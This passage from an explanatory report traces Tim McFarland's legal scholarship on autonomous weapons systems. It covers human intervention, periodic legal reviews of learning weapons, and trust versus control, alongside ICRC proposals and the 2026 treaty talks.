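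The kind of target also matters. A warship is a military objective by nature and will still be one when the weapon arrives, but a house is one only while soldiers use it, and they may leave. People are harder still, because a soldier who surrenders or is badly wounded after the launch is no longer a lawful target. The ICRC doubts that a pre-programmed profile can account for that change. It notes that armed forces have mostly used AWS against missiles, radars and warships, away from civilians and under supervision, but it sees this becoming less common.

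The ICRC also goes further than McFarland did on learning machines. If a weapon's functioning can change after an attack has begun, in ways the user can't foresee, the ICRC thinks it is probably indiscriminate by nature and so already unlawful. In 2018 McFarland hoped that developers could keep the learning within tested limits. These positions are compatible if engineers can show in advance that the limits will hold. Otherwise the ICRC has the better argument, because a commander can't direct a weapon whose behaviour nobody can predict.

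The ICRC wants a treaty that bans autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects people can't sufficiently understand, predict or explain. For all other autonomous weapons, the treaty would limit the targets, area, duration and scale of attacks, require effective human supervision, and allow use only where there are no civilians or civilian objects. One precedent is the ban on blinding lasers, which states adopted before the weapons had spread.

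The ICRC argues that a new ban would be useful even if some AWS are already unlawful, because specific rules would give developers and users clarity and would stop military practice from eroding existing protections. Some of its proposals would also change the law. The proportionality rule allows some civilian harm, whereas the ICRC would keep AWS away from civilians altogether. McFarland's book doesn't count against such a treaty, because if current law contains no impenetrable barrier to AWS, people who want one have a good reason to negotiate it.

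### The treaty talks at the end of 2026

States have not yet managed to start treaty talks. In September 2026, nearly 130 countries agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons systems, which Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) described as a first step towards such talks. Løvold considered the expert group's report heavily watered down. Before the November conference in Geneva, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating rules to limit machines' ability to kill without human control, according to ABC News.

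The UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, wanted to prohibit AWS that target people and those that humans can't adequately understand or control, much as the ICRC does. Edwards (2026) also reported in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* that the campaign group Stop Killer Robots had counted 130 countries in favour of a binding instrument, more than the wire reports gave. During the week, the ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2026) urged states to preserve "meaningful human control" over the use of force. McFarland had questioned the usual meaning of that phrase.

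In Løvold's account of the drafting, most states at first supported negotiating a binding protocol by 2028, but they conceded much of this as the United States and Russia sought changes. The draft came to suggest that the new text would mainly "clarify" or "codify" existing law, with new rules only "where necessary". That would have suited people who, like McFarland, start from existing law, but even this wording was replaced by the promise to "elaborate" an instrument. The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026) reported that the conference chair, Julien Thöni, said the states had agreed to start drafting, while Human Rights Watch called the result "disappointing".

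Supporters of a treaty could also pursue one outside the convention. The UN General Assembly votes by majority, so no single state can block a decision, and Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* gives an idea of the support there. But voting for a resolution is easier than accepting a ban, and a new treaty would not bind states that stayed out of it. The 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines was also made outside the convention, and neither the United States nor Russia has joined it.

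## What did he add at Queensland, and what is his role now?

At the University of Queensland, McFarland studied how closely a person must supervise any AWS that existing law allows, and when an armed force's lawyers must check it again. Between 2020 and 2023 he wrote three papers alone and one with Zena Assaad, who has also written about blame when people and machines work as a team. These papers are more practical than his earlier work, though they leave some difficult judgements to commanders and reviewers.

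### The Queensland group and its funding

McFarland joined the law school's Law and the Future of War Research Group. Rain Liivoja, his former supervisor, leads the group, according to the University of Queensland's *Shaping the laws of autonomous military systems*. The group mainly studies the autonomous functions of military platforms, systems and weapons. The publications in the University of Queensland's *Research Papers* show roughly how the members divided the work. Eve Massingham wrote about uncrewed military aircraft and the radio links they need, and Simon McKenzie asked when the law of the sea treats an uncrewed vessel as a ship. Both also wrote about reviewing weapons, which overlaps with McFarland's work.

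The Australian government funds the group through Trusted Autonomous Systems, a defence research centre, according to the Lowy Institute's *Eve Massingham*. McFarland's policy briefs acknowledge the same funding and state that the opinions are his own. The funding may have influenced which questions the group asked. For example, a paper on how much human intervention an attack requires assumes that someone will build the weapon.

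In September 2020 Liivoja, Massingham, McFarland and McKenzie wrote on the centre's blog about whether the law already prohibits AWS. Like McFarland in his book, they concluded that it doesn't prohibit them as a class, and they took no position on whether it should. A particular weapon must be judged by its normal intended use, not by a hypothetical freak accident or an unlikely situation in which it would do no harm. They gave the Martens Clause little weight, because the general rules on weapons have been in writing since 1977.

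If a weapon passes that test, its lawful use depends on how confident the user can be about the result. The team's example is a land-based AWS that attacks armed vehicles but can't clearly identify people. In a patrolled zone with no civilians, a commander could use it without legal difficulty. In farmland where farmers carry guns against predators, the commander might have to change its settings. In a dense, violent city, using it would be legally problematic. The law has never fixed the level of confidence required. The team thought the standard of a "reasonable military commander" would arguably apply, and cited the Aegis system on warships as evidence that users can understand a highly autonomous weapon well enough.

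McFarland also wrote two shorter works in 2021. "The concept of autonomy" is a chapter in a book on cyber operations that Liivoja co-edited for a NATO research centre in Tallinn. The essay on the *jus ad bellum* discusses the use of force in self-defence. In the podcast interview, he and McKenzie also talked about what gets overlooked in the debate over the morality and legality of AWS.

### How much must a person be able to intervene?

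In 2018 McFarland counted a weapon's program as a form of human control, which left open how much a person must still do during an attack. In *Minimum levels of human intervention in autonomous attacks* (2022), he separates broad control from direct control. Armed forces exercise broad control when they train personnel, write rules of engagement, vet targets and review weapons. An operator exercises direct control by assessing a target, aiming and pulling the trigger. By "intervention" McFarland means direct control, which autonomy may take away from the operator.

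IHL doesn't state a minimum level of intervention, so McFarland derives one from existing duties. Those who plan or decide on an attack must take precautions, and those who carry it out must take constant care to spare civilians. Both duties require enough information about the attack and enough influence over the weapon. The minimum is therefore whatever each person needs to meet their own obligations. Suppose the radar drone from the earlier example is about to dive on a radar beside a hospital. An officer with a duty to stop the attack would need a picture of the target and a way to recall the drone. Over open sea, where the only ships nearby are enemy warships, the officer might need much less.

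The amount of intervention this requires in practice is less clear. McFarland notes that some treaty provisions suggest a very high standard, yet armed forces fire missiles they can't steer in flight and leave mines unattended for long periods. An AWS may also reduce the need for intervention without making an unlawful result more likely. He therefore proposes treating the requirement as risk management. A person responsible for an AWS must watch for developments that would make a violation unacceptably likely and respond to them, whereas a person using a manual weapon must operate it in a certain way.

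Some of these risks are specific to AWS. McFarland mentions the behaviour of complex software, the tendency of automated systems to fail in situations their developers didn't prepare them for, and "runaway failure" when nobody can intervene. In an invented example of runaway failure, 50 gunners each attack one target, and each has an independent 2% chance of hitting the wrong thing, so on average there is one wrong strike. Fifty drones share a program with a 1% chance of containing a flaw that makes every strike wrong. They average half a wrong strike, which makes them look safer, but if the flaw exists, all 50 strikes are wrong. If a supervisor can see the first result in time to stop the other drones, the worst case falls from 50 wrong strikes to one. So a low average error rate doesn't by itself justify giving up the ability to intervene.

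The weak point in McFarland's method is the word "unacceptably", because the method shows a commander what to look for but doesn't set the level of risk at which the commander must act. The nearest thing to a standard is what a reasonable commander would do, and two reasonable commanders could disagree. An enemy may also jam the radio link, which is one reason armed forces want autonomy. On McFarland's argument, they could then use the weapon only where the people responsible could meet their duties without the link.

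### When does a learning weapon need a new review?

Supervision is even harder if the weapon's behaviour changes while it is in use. This can happen with in situ learning, which continues after the weapon has gone into operation, whereas many systems learn only during development and their software then stays fixed. In 2018 McFarland told a reader it was unclear whether lawyers would have to review such a weapon repeatedly, and he and Assaad offered an answer in 2023.

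Article 36 requires a review during the "study, development, acquisition or adoption" of a new weapon. Lawyers reviewing a rifle can look at the finished design and test results, but for a weapon that learns, they would have to predict everything it might encounter, how its software would change in response, and whether each change would be lawful. McFarland and Assaad thought this might be technically impossible for all but the most tightly constrained systems. Opaque software makes the review harder still.

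Reviewers of autonomous weapons also have to consider targeting law, which a weapons review doesn't normally cover, because the software may do work that a soldier used to do. They then need a standard for the machine to meet. Soldiers may have to hold a "reasonable belief" that a target is lawful, but it is unclear how that applies to software. Some writers would require the machine to be at least as reliable as a trained person. Whatever the standard, a weapon that learns must keep meeting it as its behaviour changes.

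Many specialists therefore want periodic reviews after deployment. McFarland and Assaad supported the idea but saw a legal problem. Article 36 is meant to prevent unlawful weapons from reaching the battlefield, but by the time a lawyer examines a new behaviour, the weapon may already have used it in combat. They proposed that every review cover both the weapon's present behaviour and everything it might reasonably learn before the next review.

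This ties the timing of reviews to how fast the weapon learns. Suppose a weapon now keeps its attacks at least 100 metres from civilians, and reviewers are satisfied that attacks down to 80 metres would be lawful. If the software can reduce the distance by at most five metres a week, the next review must take place within four weeks. If nothing limits the rate of change, even a review the next day could be too late, so developers would probably have to restrict what the weapon can learn.

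McFarland and Assaad also proposed a way to decide which changes need a new review. They distinguished optimisation, in which a system finds a better way to pursue the same goal, from modification, which goes further. An optimised behaviour needs no new review as long as it doesn't increase the risk of something unlawful. Their example is a weapon that locates and shoots targets, and learns to aim ahead of a moving one. Suppose a truck 1,000 metres away crosses the line of fire at ten metres a second, and the round travels at an average of 500. The truck moves 20 metres in the two seconds the round takes to arrive. A weapon that aims at the truck's present position will miss, but after enough misses it may learn to aim 20 metres ahead, with no change in the kind of target or the purpose of the attack.

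Now suppose the weapon learns that trucks are easier to hit when they stop at a market. Its success rate rises from 60% to 90%, but people are shopping 40 metres away, and the original review had assumed that no civilians would be within 100 metres. Although the goal is still to locate and shoot trucks, this change needs a new review under McFarland and Assaad's test, because it increases the risk to civilians and raises the question of whether the state is still taking all feasible precautions. Developers could also prevent this change by building in a 100-metre limit that the software can't alter as it learns.

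The two cases can overlap. If the truck brakes just after the weapon fires, a round aimed ahead of it could land 20 metres in front, perhaps where people are waiting to cross the road. Somebody has to notice that improving the weapon's aim has also changed where its missed rounds land. McFarland and Assaad discuss research on systems that would report their own changes and so show when a review might be due. But such a system could report only the changes its developers had programmed it to detect, and a lawyer would still have to judge how those changes might affect civilians.

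Reviewers may also be unable to reach weapons in a combat zone, and few people have the necessary expertise. If each weapon learns from its own experience, a force with 500 of them could have 500 different weapons to review. An army could avoid that by pooling what the weapons learn and releasing it as one tested update, but they would then no longer learn independently in the field.

### What others have proposed since

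Tobias Vestner and Nicolò Borgesano draw the line differently. In the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms* (2025), they suggest borrowing a test from the Tallinn Manual 2.0, an expert guide to the law on cyber operations. Under this test, a "significant" change requires a new review, but a minor one that doesn't affect the weapon's operational effects does not. A weapon that learns to hit moving trucks has clearly changed its operational effects, so it might need a new review under this test but not under McFarland and Assaad's. McFarland and Assaad's test is better suited to learning weapons, because treating every improvement in accuracy as significant would require more reviews than anyone could carry out. The Tallinn test may be easier to apply, since hits are easier to measure than legal risk, although Vestner and Borgesano admit that the boundary is difficult to define.

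Two US Army lawyers, Andrew McKee and Christina Colclough, discuss a harder case in the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge*, in which an enemy puts tyres on its tanks and autonomous weapons stop recognising them. The army needs to update the software within hours, but its rules require a new headquarters review if soldiers substantially change a weapon's intended use or expected effects. McKee and Colclough would let legal advisers in the field do preliminary reviews, and let regional commands check modifications to systems headquarters has already approved. People retrain the weapon in this case, but McFarland and Assaad's question still applies. The legal risk may be unchanged if the update trains the software to recognise the same tanks under tyres, but the army needs a new review if the update also makes the software misidentify lorries carrying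 tyres as tanks.

McFarland and Assaad had ended by hoping that states would share their methods and perhaps develop universal standards. The Australian government has since brought experts together three times, in Sydney in 2023 and 2024 and in Geneva in March 2025. Eight states attended the second meeting, which covered the role of industry and the need for lawyers to work with other specialists. In their report on that meeting, *Advancing the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Wolf, Sanders, Liivoja and colleagues (2024) found that the practice of legal reviews "remains far from universal".

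At the Geneva meeting, government experts presented their national practices, including how they review autonomous and AI-enabled systems. Participants also discussed how the ICRC, civil society and academics were supporting reviews. According to *Progressing the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025), the aim was to improve state practice through voluntary sharing. McFarland and Assaad wanted this, along with a common rule on when a learning weapon needs another review. Such a rule would be a much larger step, since states would have to agree on the limits of learning as well as describe their own procedures.

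Reviews also matter to people who want a treaty. In the Lieber Institute's *Protracted Debate, Incremental Progress, Unexpected Outcomes*, Liivoja recalls that supporters of a ban at first distrusted reviews because the states that praised them most also opposed binding rules. Liivoja thinks states don't have to choose between reviews and binding rules. If they agreed to prohibit unpredictable AWS, somebody would still have to check whether a particular weapon was predictable. But only a handful of states appear to carry out reviews, so most governments would have to start doing so before they could follow McFarland and Assaad's timetable.

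### Trust, control and optimisation

McFarland's next paper, *Reconciling trust and control in the military use of artificial intelligence*, is about a mismatch between engineers and lawyers. He observes that developers often want people to trust an AI system as far as its abilities justify, even if those people can't fully predict or understand it. Lawyers and diplomats usually ask how people can control it. Existing law barely addresses the relationship between a person and a weapon, so the habits of both groups will help shape future rules. If their aims conflict, engineers could build a system that soldiers trust but can't control in the way the law requires.

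McFarland defines trust using a model by Jacovi and colleagues. It treats trust as a kind of contract in which the person relies on the system to do a specific thing in specific circumstances, such as telling a military target from a civilian one. He draws on research into how organisations manage people for two views of how trust relates to control. One is that they are substitutes, so a manager who trusts an employee more can supervise less. The other is that they reinforce each other. For instance, an officer might be more willing to rely on the radar drone because it can be recalled.

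He tentatively suggests that the law should set limits and interfere as little as possible with how a system stays within them. Designers should then make sure that operators never have to trust the system beyond those limits. The drone's operator might trust it to recognise radars inside a ten-square-kilometre box, while a separate mechanism that the learning software can't alter keeps it inside the box. This works well for area and time, which an engineer can measure, but less well for proportionality, which has no formula to write into the "contract". McFarland recognises that lawyers would have to express legal limits in terms compatible with trust, and that this would affect weapons reviews and accountability.

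The last of the four papers is the most abstract. McFarland (2024), in *Autonomous weapon systems*, complains that people often argue about one legal advantage or danger of AWS in isolation, which leaves armed forces to fit the arguments together. He proposes treating the introduction of autonomy into an armed force as a constrained optimisation problem, which in mathematics means finding the best option that satisfies certain conditions. His objective is "the optimal balance between the fundamental principles of IHL", and a solution must satisfy all the normative, technological and strategic or operational constraints.

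In outline, the problem is:

- choose: a way of using an autonomous capability
- objective: the best balance between the fundamental principles of IHL
- subject to: all normative, technological and strategic or operational constraints

Here are three invented plans for the radar drone. The six-hour search of 400 square kilometres fails a normative constraint, because the officer can't judge the likely civilian harm. The 20-minute search of ten square kilometres fails an operational one, because it would find too few radars to be worth the flight. Only the third plan passes, which is to search 50 square kilometres for an hour in terrain where tests show that the software works reliably. If several plans pass, the commander chooses the one that best balances the principles. If none pass, the commander shouldn't use the drone.

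The advantage of this framework is that it rules out any option that fails a constraint, so a commander can't excuse an unlawful plan by pointing to its military value. The objective is more of a problem, because optimisation needs a number to maximise and IHL doesn't supply one for the balance between, say, military necessity and humanity. McFarland offers only a high-level framework, which is more useful for organising the arguments than for calculating an answer.

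### What is his present role?

McFarland's last confirmed post is Research Fellow at the University of Queensland's TC Beirne School of Law. The university's profile of him listed that post in December 2025 and described him as available to supervise students. The university had much the same text online in May 2024, so the profile may not have been updated since.

The profile lists 22 works, the latest from 2023. Two of that year's articles are on other subjects. He wrote one with Brendan Walker-Munro on the splintering of the internet, and the other with Sanzhuan Guo on nationality and the Chinese diaspora in Indonesia. The list omits his 2021 essay on the *jus ad bellum*, so it may also be missing work published since 2023. A library record dates the issue containing the optimisation paper to March 2024, which makes it his most recent known publication.

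Some of the group's activity has moved to the Asia-Pacific Institute for Law and Security, which took over the podcast *Law and the Future of War* from the law school in July 2024. *A functional approach to the legal review of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, the podcast's recording of the institute's November 2024 webinar, lists Liivoja and three other specialists in weapons reviews under the institute's name. McFarland was not among the speakers, and his public profiles don't mention the institute. No later position is known.
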